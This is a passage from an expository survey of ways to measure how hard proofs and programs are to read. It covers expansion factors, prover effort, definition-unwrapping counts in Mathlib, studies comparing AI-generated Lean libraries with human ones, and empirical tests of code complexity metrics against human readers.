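The de Bruijn factor applies this idea to whole texts. Nicolaas de Bruijn, who created the early proof language Automath, observed that the ratio of formal to informal length stays roughly constant from one text to another. Freek Wiedijk later measured it on compressed files, so that long names and indentation counted for less, and found ratios of around four. A ratio that barely changes between texts can't tell anyone which text is harder, but the ratio for a single step can vary enormously:

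expansion of step i = formal length of step i / informal length of step i.

If a twelve-line proof becomes 60 formal lines, its overall expansion factor is 5. But one informal line might account for 45 of those formal lines, and the other eleven for the remaining 15. It makes sense for a reader to start with that one line, because the author left out the most there.

Expansion is misleading when a step is obvious to people for reasons that a formal language can't express briefly. Anyone who draws a loop that doesn't cross itself can see that it has an inside and an outside. This is the Jordan curve theorem, and formal proofs of it run to thousands of lines because they have to cover every continuous loop of this kind, including ones nobody could draw. Smaller obstacles also add lines. Lean treats the whole number 3 and the real number 3 as different objects, so a step that mixes them may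 need several lines of conversion that a reader never thinks about.

It can also be far too low. One student's leap in Weber's study, from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n", can be a single line in Lean because Mathlib contains the missing theorem, but an undergraduate who has never met that theorem may be stuck. Tactics have the same effect. Lean's `ring` tactic proves identities such as

a⁴ + 4b⁴ = (a² + 2ab + 2b²)(a² − 2ab + 2b²)

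in one word, while a person has to multiply out the brackets. Counting the kernel steps behind the tactic instead gives a large number, which overstates the difficulty, because the multiplication is tedious but takes no thought. And formal length depends on who wrote the formal text, as the Riemann proofs show. A step can expand a great deal simply because the program that formalised it took a detour.

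### How hard a prover has to work

The other substitute is to give an automated prover two consecutive lines of the proof, with the results established so far, and let it fill the gap. The time it takes, the number of inferences it tries or the length of the proof it finds serves as the difficulty of the step. This is closer than expansion to what readers do, because they also have to find the missing reasons. It also doesn't depend on how well someone formalised the step, although someone still has to translate the two lines into formal statements.

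In 1981, the logician Martin Davis defined an inference as obvious if it needs at most one instance of each general premise. Suppose f is an increasing function, so that x < y always implies f(x) < f(y), and suppose a < b. Then f(a) < f(b) is obvious, because it uses the premise that f is increasing once. But f(f(a)) < f(f(b)) is not obvious by this definition, because it uses that premise twice, once for a and b and again for f(a) and f(b). Most mathematicians would see both at a glance, but a count of instances is still useful as a warning, since a step that needs the same premise nine times in different ways is probably hard for people.

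Provers can also struggle with things that people find easy. Even a child can see why, if eleven pigeons share ten holes, some hole contains at least two of them. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that a resolution proof of this fact grows exponentially with the number of holes. Resolution has no way to count, so it has to work through the possible arrangements, whereas a prover with a counting rule finishes at once. For long calculations, a prover's running time can overstate or understate the difficulty for a person. A prover without arithmetic may run out of time on a sum that a person does in her head, while one with a good algebra procedure instantly checks an identity that would take her an hour.

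Prover effort also depends on which facts the prover may use. A prover may finish a step in a second if the user supplies the three lemmas the step needs, but take minutes or fail if it has to search all of Mathlib for them. A reader faces a similar search, but she starts from what she remembers of the subject. The experimenter therefore has to fix the prover, the time limit and the set of available facts before comparing steps, and even then the times mostly reflect those choices.

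A prover's failures are probably more useful than its exact times. If several provers with different methods all fill a gap within a few seconds, the gap is likely to be routine. If they all fail, someone should look at it. Weber's study could be used to test this, by comparing how provers perform on the assertions that mathematicians accepted at once and on those they accepted only after some work. If the results are similar for both groups, prover effort is a poor guide to which steps need an expert's time.

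## Measuring what the reader must already know

An undergraduate can get stuck on a line that is obvious to a number theorist, as happened with the step from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n". A measure based only on the proof's text will therefore misjudge the difficulty for at least one of them.

Mathematicians use definitions and lemmas to pack a lot into a few words. Someone who has worked with compact spaces for years handles the phrase "compact space" as one chunk, without thinking about the open covers in its definition. Ruelle (2022), in *The Nature of Properly Human Mathematics*, argues that people organise mathematics around named concepts and short formulations partly because their working memory is limited. But a name only helps readers who know what it stands for. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) similarly argues that when a computer's decision is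 explained to an expert, it matters whether the basic units of the explanation already mean something to them, as "neurological disorder" does to a doctor.

Commelin and Topaz (2023), in *Abstraction Boundaries and Spec Driven Development in Pure Mathematics*, say that most of the difficulty that rewriting can't remove comes from a proof's prerequisites. A proof may draw on many areas, or it may come at the end of a long development in one. Their rough measure is the time a typical mathematician would need to understand the proof from scratch. For most research that would be years, which is impractical to measure directly. But a formal library records every definition and theorem that a proof depends on, and a program can count those.

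### Wrapped length, unwrapped length and depth

Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) use three counts in *Compression Is All You Need*. The wrapped length of a definition or theorem is the number of tokens (names and symbols) in its text as written. Its unwrapped length is the number of symbols after names are repeatedly replaced with what they stand for, until only primitive symbols remain. Its depth is the number of layers of names between it and the primitives, along the longest route.

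Suppose D₁ stands for "x x", D₂ for "D₁ D₁", and so on up to D₁₀, which stands for "D₉ D₉". Each definition has a wrapped length of 2, so all ten take 20 tokens. Expanding D₁₀ gives two copies of D₉, then four of D₈, and finally 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies of x. D₁₀ has a depth of 10. An eleventh definition would add two tokens and double the expanded text. *Towards MKM in the Large* (2010), a paper on software for managing mathematical knowledge, states the general rule that modular design can save space exponentially in the depth of reuse. It calls the reverse process flattening, which is close to what Sernau's team did to the Riemann proof before compressing it again.

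Nobody has to write the expansion out to measure it. If an item refers w₁ times to v₁, w₂ times to v₂ and so on, then

unwrapped length = w₁ × (unwrapped length of v₁) + … + wₖ × (unwrapped length of vₖ),

and a program can work upwards from the primitives, which have length 1.

### Compression in Mathlib

Aksenov and colleagues computed these counts for the October 2025 version of Mathlib, which has about 464,000 definitions, theorems and other named items. They treated Lean's core library as the primitives. The median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer of depth, as in the example above, and the maximum depth is about 300 layers. The median wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at nearly every depth. The longest unwrapped item, a theorem in algebraic geometry, has around 10¹⁰⁴ symbols.

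These numbers alone are a poor guide to difficulty. Mathlib's theorem that zero is infinitesimal has a wrapped length of 8 and an unwrapped length of about 3.6 × 10³¹, yet anyone who knows what an infinitesimal is will accept it at once. Wrapped length can instead understate difficulty, because a call to a tactic counts as one token however much work it does. Aksenov and colleagues counted tactics this way so that automation would not swamp the results.

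They also conclude, much more broadly, that human mathematics, the part people discover and value, is a small and unusually compressible part of all valid formal deductions. They illustrate compressibility with two toy languages. In one, the order of symbols doesn't matter, so a text is just a tally. Adding five names, for 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000, is enough to write any number up to 999,999 in at most 54 tokens. In the other language, order matters. With a two-letter alphabet, naming all 1,024 strings of ten letters shortens a text by at most a factor of ten, however long the text is. Mathlib's measurements look more like those of the tally.

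The conclusion is a conjecture, and the measurements support only part of it. Mathlib contains mathematics that people chose to formalise, so it can't show that all other mathematics compresses badly. To argue that, Aksenov and colleagues rely on widely held but unproved beliefs about computation, for instance that typical claims of the form "no assignment of true and false satisfies this long formula" have no short proofs. They also can't say which of Mathlib's names correspond to 10 and 100 in the tally, and call this a deep open problem. The doubling is weaker evidence than it looks, because it will happen in any library where a typical item refers about twice to the layer below, whoever wrote it. Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, computed a variant of unwrapped length for human-written and AI-generated libraries, and found that it varies as much among Mathlib's subject areas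 as among the libraries.

### What intermediate claims save

In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) measures how much intermediate claims shorten individual proofs. A small example is the proof that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The proof's author first proves a ≤ c, calls this h, and then derives the conclusion from h. Logicians call such a claim a cut. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen showed that proofs in standard systems of logic can always do without cuts. The cut-free form replaces each use of a claim with the claim's own proof. Here the proof uses h only once, so the cut-free form is slightly shorter. If it used h five times, the cut-free form would contain five copies of the argument for a ≤ c. The logician George Boolos found an extreme case of the growth that Statman proved, an inference whose proof takes a few pages with cuts but would not fit in the physical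 universe without them.

Whether a claim saves space depends on its size and how often the proof uses it. If its proof has p steps and there are u uses, copying it takes u × p steps, and naming it takes about p + u + 1. The name pays for itself when

(u − 1) × p > u + 1.

A ten-step argument that occurs twice is worth naming, since 10 > 3, but a two-step argument that occurs three times is not, since 4 is not greater than 4.

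In October 2026 Aryal applied this to a library of Lean mathematics by an OpenAI model, compiling 96 of its 524 projects, chosen at random. Aryal compared them with Mathlib and two human research efforts, the formalisations of Carleson's theorem and of sphere eversion. To find out how much a proof can be compressed, a program expands all the proof's claims, then looks for repeated pieces and names each one if doing so shortens the proof. The share realised is the saving from the author's own claims, arranged as well as possible, divided by the saving the program finds.

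| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that are larger with their intermediate claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Share of available compression realised | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| Same share, in proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |
| Intermediate claims per 100 steps, median project | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.20 |

The OpenAI model thus named many claims that it used only once, and left unnamed many pieces that it repeated.

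Aryal tested whether automation or proof length could explain the gap in realised compression between Mathlib's proofs and OpenAI's. Automated tactics such as `omega`, which settles problems in whole-number arithmetic, add long justifications to a proof, and authors can't name anything inside them. These justifications make up 32 per cent of the steps in OpenAI's proofs and 9 per cent in Mathlib's. Leaving out every proof that uses automation only narrows the gap from 42 percentage points to 31. Length doesn't explain the gap either, because Mathlib also does better among proofs of similar size, from 30 steps upwards. Aryal also checked the software's results against theorems they must obey. One test failed on more than half of the Mathlib proofs it applied to and exposed errors in the code, which Anthropic's coding agent had written. After several corrections, every proof passed.

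Several first impressions of OpenAI's proofs changed with further analysis. The proofs are longer than Mathlib's, with a median of 27 steps against 18.5, but mostly because they call more automation, and proofs in the human research projects are just as long. OpenAI's proofs also seemed to have slightly more to gain from their authors' claims, but this difference disappeared in proofs without automation. With 67 projects, the lemmas in OpenAI's library seemed to save more than Mathlib's, but the difference was no longer significant with 94.

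The percentages in the table are also shares of a small reduction. Naming every repeated piece worth naming would shrink a typical Mathlib proof by about 3 per cent from its cut-free size, and a typical OpenAI proof by about 8 per cent. There are exceptions, such as Mathlib's proof that a certain 8-by-8 matrix has determinant 1, which the same method would cut from 561,653 steps to 21,052. Because the method recognises only exact repetition, it also misses the kind of lemma mathematicians value most, a general statement that they apply to several different cases.

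A claim that lengthens a proof can still help its reader. Mathlib's proofs use 74 per cent of their intermediate claims exactly once. In the small example, a reader who has reached a ≤ c can forget b, which is worth an extra step. So the 40 per cent shows that OpenAI's proofs are longer than they need to be, but only an experiment with readers could show whether they are harder to check.

### Reuse across whole libraries

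Asher and Pellegrino of Project Numina, which builds AI for mathematics, published their census of Lean code in November 2026. They measured the connections between proofs as well as the proofs themselves. The census covers three human-written libraries, Mathlib, CSLib (computer science) and PhysLib (physics), where people review every contribution. It also covers four libraries written by AI systems, FormalFrontier, Tau Ceti, CSLib Frontier and Atlas, which received little or no line-by-line review. Finally, it includes Mathlib's archive, a collection of one-off proofs that the Mathlib community writes and reviews outside the main library.

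| | Human-written libraries | AI-generated libraries | Mathlib's archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate claims per theorem | 0.21–0.64 | 0.81–3.22 | 0.89 |
| Theorems with at least one such claim | 10–21% | 25–49% | 31% |
| Items that no other file can use | 1–4% | 14–37% | 3% |
| Theorems whose user must supply three or more arguments | 23–31% | 44–54% | 19% |

The archive column is the most informative. People wrote the archive, but its use of intermediate claims resembles that of the AI-generated libraries. An author who wants to prove one theorem has little reason to turn each step into a lemma for others, so part of what looks like a machine style may come from the purpose of the proofs. Purpose doesn't explain how the AI-generated libraries differ from Mathlib in the last two rows, where the archive resembles the rest of Mathlib.

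In Atlas and CSLib Frontier, more than half of the text is in items that the library uses exactly once, compared with about a third in Mathlib. Most of these items support further items, so they form long chains of lemmas that are each used once. In the other two AI-generated libraries, the shares are 37 and 42 per cent, no different from those in CSLib and PhysLib.

Asher and Pellegrino computed several dozen statistics and reported those that best illustrated the differences, which makes the contrast look sharper than a random selection would. They did not control for subject, and the number of intermediate claims per theorem varies by a factor of seventeen among Mathlib's areas. They also have not checked whether the statistics improve when someone improves the code, and they leave open whether the statistics reflect what reviewers and maintainers mean by quality.

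### When new names slow readers down

An author can lower the median proof length in a library by splitting proofs into lemmas. For example, a theorem might have a statement of 33 tokens, about the median in the human-written libraries, and a proof of 120 tokens. Splitting the proof into six lemmas of 20 tokens each makes every proof look short. But if each lemma also has a 33-token statement, the total rises from 153 tokens to more than 310. Even someone who read only the statements and left the proofs to the kernel would have to read 198 tokens, more than the whole original. Wrapped length is therefore safe to use only as a total over everything the reader has to read.

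Experiments on a simpler kind of text suggest that new names in themselves add to the reader's work. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people sets of rules that supposedly explained what a computer would recommend to an alien, such as which foods to offer when the weather is sunny and the alien is calm. They used aliens so that nobody would have relevant knowledge, and told participants that each question was about a different alien. In a parallel version, the computer recommended medicines. Participants had to predict a recommendation, verify one, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a difference. The researchers recorded time, accuracy and how easy participants found each explanation to use.

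In one study, researchers varied the number and length of the rules, how often conditions recurred, and how many new concepts the rules contained. They named and defined some concepts and spelled out others in full wherever they occurred. In all three tasks, the number of new concepts affected performance more than how often conditions recurred did, whether the concepts were named or spelled out.

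*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) is an earlier study of this kind that used only verification. If several rules mention "rainy or windy", defining "stormy" as "rainy or windy" shortens all of them. Yet people were faster when the rules spelled the concept out, which the researchers did not expect. People also liked that version better.

Mathematicians may still have good reason to make definitions. The rule sets were a few lines long, so participants had little chance to get used to a name. If learning a definition takes a minute and each use then saves five seconds, it takes twelve uses to make up for that minute. A long proof may use a definition hundreds of times, far more than a short puzzle would. The 2018 study also raises the question of whether the trade-off changes when the inputs are very large. Still, Aryal's rule would name a ten-step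 argument the second time it appears, and the argument might have to appear many more times before the name saves the reader any time. So the version of a proof with the fewest symbols may well not be the easiest to read.

### Modules and the spread of doubt

Splitting a proof helps most when a reader can use one part without knowing what is inside it. Programmers call this modularity, and the logician Jeremy Avigad argues in *Mathematics and language* (2015) that understanding it in software should help explain how ordinary mathematics achieves the same benefits. Asher and Pellegrino give the example of the real numbers, which Mathlib builds from Cauchy sequences, whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another. Nearly all of the library relies only on a few basic properties of the real numbers, such as the rules of arithmetic. A reader of a calculus proof needs those properties and can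 ignore the construction.

Commelin and Topaz call this separation of statement from proof an abstraction boundary. Lean enforces it for theorems, because once the kernel has accepted a proof, later work can use only the statement. In written mathematics, authors often break it. A phrase such as "by the proof of Lemma 4.2" makes readers go through a proof they could otherwise have skipped, so a count of dependencies should then include that whole proof.

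Modules may also affect how people come to believe a proof. Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, start from the old puzzle of why mathematicians are confident of long proofs. If each step has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a chain of more than about 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error, yet mathematicians trust much longer proofs. Part of the answer is that proofs are networks, so a claim can have several lines of support. With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, a single chain of 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of containing an error, but two independent chains of 50 steps to the same conclusion have only a 16 per cent chance of both containing one.

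In their model, a person's belief in a claim depends on her belief in the claims that support it and in the claims that follow from it, so a plausible conclusion can also raise her confidence in the steps behind it. They applied the model to the networks of 48 proofs in Coq (another proof assistant) and four human texts, including Euclid and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. With an error rate of 1 per cent per step, average belief in the final theorem was above 0.9 in every case. Doubt can spread through the network as quickly as confidence, but modules limit its spread, so a reader can make up her mind about one group of claims before settling the rest.

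This is a model of belief, and no readers took part. It describes how people become sure of a theorem, and the same mechanism can make them sure of a false one. But it gives a reason to look at how lemmas connect as well as how many there are. The jump to near-certainty can't happen in a single chain or an ordinary tree, where no claim is used more than once. Long runs of single-use lemmas, like those in Atlas, come close to that shape, so a reader who doubts one lemma finds nothing else in the proof to support it.

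### Counting from what a reader knows

A text measure can allow for background if it starts from a list of the definitions and theorems that a reader knows. A program follows every reference in the proof, but stops whenever it reaches something on the list. Then

reading load = wrapped length of the proof + wrapped lengths of all the unknown items it reaches, each counted once.

If the reader relies on the kernel to check the proofs of lemmas, the program should count only the lemmas' statements. For D₁₀ in the earlier example, the load depends heavily on where the reader starts.

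| What the reader knows | New tokens to read | Length when expanded to what she knows | Unknown layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only x | 20 | 1,024 | 10 |
| D₇ | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| D₉ | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The reading load assumes that a reader learns each definition once and remembers it, while the expanded length assumes that she works it out again at every use. Most people are between the two, and probably much closer to the first when the definitions have good names. Nobody seems to have tested either count on readers of proofs.

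A measure of this kind would explain why competent judges can disagree about which of two proofs is harder. Suppose proof A relies on 300 tokens of definitions from number theory and 50 from analysis, and proof B relies on 50 from number theory and 300 from analysis. For a number theorist who knows no analysis, A has 50 new tokens and B has 300. For an analyst who knows no number theory, these numbers are reversed. Averaging their judgements would make the proofs look equally hard, although they are not equally hard for either reader.

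A list of what the reader already knows is hard to get right. For a class of students, the syllabus is a reasonable start. For a specialist, an experimenter could use the results she cites in her own papers and test her on a sample of the rest. Definitions that a machine invented for a single proof are easy to handle, because no reader can know them in advance.

Another approach is to estimate familiarity from the text. Aryal trained a simple language model on Mathlib to predict each token from the four before it, then measured how badly it predicted other code, in bits per token. The score was 5.15 on parts of Mathlib that the model had not seen, 6.67 on human research projects and 7.00 on OpenAI's library. But 76 per cent of the gap between Mathlib and OpenAI's library came from names, and the parts of the research projects written for inclusion in Mathlib had exactly the same score as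 Mathlib itself. Asher and Pellegrino likewise found that such distances mostly reflect vocabulary, because CSLib and PhysLib are as far from Mathlib as any of the AI-generated libraries. A measure based on wording would count a standard lemma under an odd name as new, even though a specialist may need only a moment to recognise it.

Some knowledge never appears in a library. Commelin and Topaz mention "connectivity reduction" in combinatorics, where people prove results about graphs and similar objects by first reducing to connected ones. The technique has too many variations to be a single theorem, so a program can't list it among the things a reader knows, although it greatly affects how fast a combinatorialist reads.

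Readers can also be wrong about what they know. Commelin and Topaz point out that in Hassler Whitney's book on geometric integration, "smooth" means only that a function has a continuous first derivative. Most mathematicians today use the word for functions with derivatives of every order. A reader who assumes the modern meaning won't look up the definition, and the program will have counted no work for it because the word is on her list. She may then check every step correctly but misunderstand the theorem.

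## What research on reading programs shows about complexity measures

Programmers have scored the difficulty of code since the 1970s, using measures they call metrics. *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, by Peitek, Apel and colleagues, notes that 226 studies proposed or analysed nearly 300 metrics between 2010 and 2015. Companies build metrics into tools that warn programmers when part of a program looks too complex. Hardly anyone has tested the proof measures described so far on readers, but researchers have compared the best-known code metrics with thousands of individual readings. Most of the metrics did badly, partly for reasons that also apply to proofs.

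### Four scores for one program

The simplest metric is the number of lines of code, usually without blank lines and comments. In the 1970s Maurice Halstead proposed counting symbols instead. He divided them into operators, such as + and =, and operands, the names and numbers that operators act on. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) gives his formulas. If a program has N symbols, of which n are distinct, then

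volume = N × log₂ n,

difficulty = (distinct operators / 2) × (total operands / distinct operands),

effort = difficulty × volume.

The line `total = price + price * rate` has three operators, all distinct, and four operands, three of them distinct. So N is 7 and n is 6. The volume is 7 × 2.58 ≈ 18, the difficulty is 1.5 × 4/3 = 2, and the effort is about 36.

Thomas McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, from 1976, ignores symbols and counts decisions. It starts at 1 and adds 1 for each point where the program can go more than one way, such as an "if" or a loop. SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 because it thought McCabe's count missed what makes code hard to follow. This metric also adds 1 for each decision, but then adds another 1 for every decision that encloses it. The two metrics differ on programs such as these:

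```
In sequence          Nested

if a: x = 1          if a:
if b: y = 1              if b:
if c: z = 1                  if c: x = 1
```

| | In sequence | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Cognitive complexity | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

The first program has eight possible routes through it, and the second has only four. But a reader can deal with the first program one condition at a time, while to understand the last line of the second, they must remember that a, b and c all hold. A proof with cases inside cases likewise requires its reader to remember several conditions at once.

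Kushwaha, Srinivasa Ragavan and Roy (2025), in *A Measure Based Generalizable Approach to Understandability*, argue that nearly all such metrics measure how much a reader must remember, whatever their designers intended. These include spatial metrics, which use the distance between a function's definition and its use, much as the mean index distance does for Metamath proofs. Memory is one of six dimensions in their scheme. The metrics above leave out others, such as whether related material belongs together and how hard a pattern is to recognise.

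### What happened when people read the code

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues ran the broadest test, reported in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (2019). They chose 50 Java methods (named pieces of a program), each 30 to 70 lines long, and asked 63 people, including 38 undergraduates and 13 professional developers, to understand up to eight each. Participants could look up anything they liked. When they clicked "I understood the method", the method disappeared and they answered three questions about it. These asked what a name in the method meant, why the method called another part of the same system, and why it used something from outside that system. The experiment produced 444 readings.

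The researchers compared these with 121 metrics, mostly of the code but also of its documentation and the developer's experience. After removing near-duplicates they had 73, and 51 of those had no correlation as large as 0.1 with any outcome. The largest correlation for any single metric was 0.16. Only one metric had even a weak relation to time. Combining metrics helped somewhat, and the best model's predictions correlated at 0.37 with the share of correct answers. But predictions of reading time were typically wrong by about two minutes, and the average reading took only 143 seconds.

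Part of the trouble was that results varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. Scalabrino and colleagues give an example of four lines of code that fetch a cookie from a web browser. The names are clear, but a developer who has never used that library can't tell whether the call might return nothing. Readers also sometimes overestimated their own understanding. They claimed to understand the method in about 69 per cent of readings, but in nearly three out of ten of those they got at most one of the three questions right.

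In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) reached a more favourable result for one metric, cognitive complexity. They collected data from ten earlier experiments, with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 readings, computed the cognitive complexity of each piece, and pooled the correlations.

| Outcome | Experiments | Pieces of code | Pooled correlation | Range |
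|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings (higher means easier) | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Time and errors combined | 6 | 269 | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

The metric predicts time fairly well, ratings less well, and correct answers hardly at all. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers spent longer on harder code and so still answered correctly. This is plausible, and it is another reason to record time and errors together. Results also varied widely between experiments. In one, readers answered more questions correctly when the code had higher complexity.

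The 0.54 can't be compared directly with the much lower correlations in the 2019 study, because Scalabrino and colleagues compared metrics with individual readings, while Muñoz Barón and colleagues first averaged all the readings of each piece of code. If a metric measured the difficulty of every method perfectly, but difficulty accounted for only a tenth of the variation in individual reading times, its correlation with those times would be √0.1, or about 0.32. Averaging over nine readers per method would cancel much of the variation between people and raise the correlation to √0.5, or about 0.71. The papers also use different coefficients, and 0.54 corresponds to about 0.36 on the 2019 study's scale. A correlation with averages shows how well a metric ranks texts for a group, but it is little help in predicting how long the next reader will take.

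The pooled result also doesn't show that cognitive complexity beats cruder metrics. In a 2023 paper, Luigi Lavazza and colleagues reused data from several earlier experiments and found that cognitive complexity tracked understanding about as well as traditional metrics such as line count. Adding it to a model barely improved the predictions. Longer code has more room for nested decisions, so some of the 0.54 may reflect size.

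### Sixteen programs in a brain scanner

Peitek and colleagues used brain imaging in their 2021 study because behaviour can show that a reader struggled but often not why. Nineteen students lay in a scanner that measures changes in blood oxygen and worked out what 16 Java programs would print. Each program was at most 30 lines long, and the students had up to 60 seconds for each. Afterwards they sorted the programs into piles by complexity. The researchers were especially interested in a network of brain regions that is active when the mind wanders and less active when people concentrate.

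They compared 41 metrics with the results, including DepDegree, which is based on data flow, a kind of metric the earlier studies had mostly neglected. For each operation, DepDegree counts the earlier assignments that could have supplied the values the operation uses, which is close to counting the arrows in a proof graph.

| Metric | Correct answers | Time, as published | Time, using program averages | Activity in a mind-wandering region | Students' ratings of complexity |
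|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | −0.46 | 0.22 | 0.43 | −0.39 | 0.16 |
| Halstead | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.40 | −0.42 | 0.20 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.04 | −0.07 |
| DepDegree | −0.41 | 0.26 | 0.48 | −0.29 | 0.16 |

The published correlations with line count are twice as strong for correct answers as for time. This seems to be because the correlations for correct answers were calculated from averages and those for time from individual readings. The paper also lists the average time for each program, and correlating the metrics with those averages gives the third column of figures, where the difference disappears. Averaging nearly doubles the correlation for time, even though the students and programs are the same.

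With only 16 programs, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.36 to stand out from chance, so nobody can tell from this table whether lines, symbols or data dependencies matter most. The table does count against cyclomatic complexity, which has almost no relation to anything measured. Two 17-line programs show why. One checks for a hurricane and has a cyclomatic complexity of 7, yet every student got it right, in 21.5 seconds on average. The other averages a list of numbers and has a complexity of only 3, but just 47 per cent of students got it right, and they took 49 seconds. In the hurricane program, students could ignore the remaining conditions once they had found the one that applied, but cyclomatic complexity counts every path, whether or not a reader has to follow it.

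Line count predicted errors better here than cognitive complexity had in the pooled data, perhaps because the 60-second limit kept students from spending extra time on harder code. The students' own sorting predicted errors best, correlating with correct answers at −0.77. Readers whose judgments of a single text are unreliable may therefore still rank a set of texts well. Peitek and colleagues recommend using a few simple metrics with a known effect on readers, such as how deeply loops are nested, rather than looking for one formula that covers everything.

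More recent work has moved towards measuring the reader directly. *GazePrinter* (2026) points out that a metric computed from code gives the same value on a programmer's second reading, even though she already knows what the code does. *NRevisit* (2025) instead divides the code into regions and counts how often a reader's eyes return to each. These counts had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with mental load estimated from electrical activity in the brain. This fits what Inglis and Alcock saw in mathematicians, who kept returning to the previous line when a step needed a reason. But returns can't be counted until someone has read the text, so the counts could help test a text measure for proofs but can't replace one.

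### Small patterns that mislead readers

A single score for a file also can't show where in the file readers go wrong. In 2017 Dan Gopstein and colleagues took the opposite approach and looked for the smallest pieces of code that people misread, which they called atoms of confusion. One example in the language C is

`a = b++;`

which copies b into a and then adds 1 to b. If b is 5, a becomes 5, but a reader who does the addition first will say 6. The plain version is

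`a = b; b = b + 1;`

Gopstein and colleagues asked 73 people to work out what tiny programs would print. Some programs contained a suspected "atom of confusion", a small code pattern that might mislead readers, and others were plain equivalents. People made significantly more errors on the programs with the suspected atoms.

The usual metrics either score the two versions the same or rank them in the wrong order. Both versions have a cyclomatic complexity of 1 and a cognitive complexity of 0. Not counting semicolons, the confusing version has four symbols, all distinct, so its Halstead volume is 4 × log₂ 4 = 8. The plain version has eight symbols, five of them distinct, and a volume of about 19, so Halstead volume ranks it as harder than the version people misread.

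*Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) repeated the experiment with 132 computer science students. Each saw seven programs, chosen at random with or without an atom, wrote down what each would print, and rated how certain they were. The rating matters because a reader who is wrong but certain won't go back to check. Seven of the 14 patterns tested made errors significantly more likely. The other seven did not, though experienced programmers might well have suspected them too, so a list of confusing patterns needs testing like any other measure.

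The patterns are also common outside the laboratory. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) reviews studies that found them in large projects such as the Linux kernel. It also reviews research on Java that linked them to code that later needed fixing. Work on Python found that they require more visual effort.

Lean also has conventions that may mislead readers. Subtraction on the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … can't give a negative result, so Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. The claim that n − 1 + 1 = n for every natural number n therefore looks obvious but is false for n = 0. Dividing by zero also gives 0 instead of an error. A reader checking a formal statement could easily miss either convention, and neither makes the statement longer. Gopstein's method would work well for testing them. Experimenters would show half the participants the claim about every n and the other half the claim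 restricted to n ≥ 1, then ask everyone whether it is true. They would get a list of places where a warning is worth showing, which a reviewer could use more easily than a score for the whole file.

### Looking for mistakes in other people's code

Checking a proof is more like code review than like working out what a program prints. In code review, a colleague reads a change and looks for mistakes before it goes into a shared program.

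In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 50 people, 46 of them professionals, reviewed one small code change and two large ones, all with seeded errors. They found 59 per cent of the errors in the small change and 35 per cent in the large ones. Since the errors differed, the researchers also compared a single kind, two arguments in the wrong order. Reviewers caught this error 76 per cent of the time in the small change. In one of the large changes, when it came first, they caught one such error only 36 per cent of the time. Size therefore affects how likely a reviewer is to notice an error as well as how many errors there are to find. The experiment can't show whether the cause is overload or impatience.

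Forty-five of the reviewers also took a memory test in which they had to remember letters while doing sums. Their scores had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how many ordinary errors they found, but a modest one (0.24) with finding errors that can only be seen by combining information from several places. This is the best evidence so far that memory matters for checking, and it comes mostly from professionals. But the effect is limited. Time spent on the review had a correlation of 0.44 with finding these errors, and some people with excellent memories found none of them.

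The experiment also tested Baum and colleagues' theory that a good order keeps related parts together and presents information before the reader needs it. Lindsay and colleagues apply much the same idea when they reorder Metamath proofs to lower the pebble count. Each reviewer read the two large changes in orders that the theory ranked differently. The median was 10.1 errors found per hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but the means were only 9.9 and 9.1, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). When asked which large change was more complicated, 26 reviewers chose the one in the worse order and 13 chose the other. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 60 reviewers, and the 50 they had were too few to show whether order matters. An experiment on reordered proofs would probably need more than 50 readers.

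The order in which reviewers see whole files may have a larger effect. Most review tools list files alphabetically, and people start at the top. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) reports an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 participants were 64 per cent more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last. Rahman and colleagues then looked for signs of this effect in 330,343 past changes to 182 open-source projects. Of the files in first position, 56.7 per cent were later involved in a bug fix, compared with 61.5 per cent of those in position 30. The gap is small, and because position depends on a file's name, files near the end may differ in kind from those at the start. The effect on attention was clearer, with each additional file in a change lowering the odds that a given file received any comment by about 8.7 per cent. At that rate, ten more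 files would cut the odds by 60 per cent.

Review comments are easy to count, but a higher count may not mean a better review. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) describes an evaluation in which a new file order led 29 expert reviewers to write 23 per cent more comments. Rahman and colleagues, however, found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. The same caution applies to counting comments in studies of how people review Lean code.

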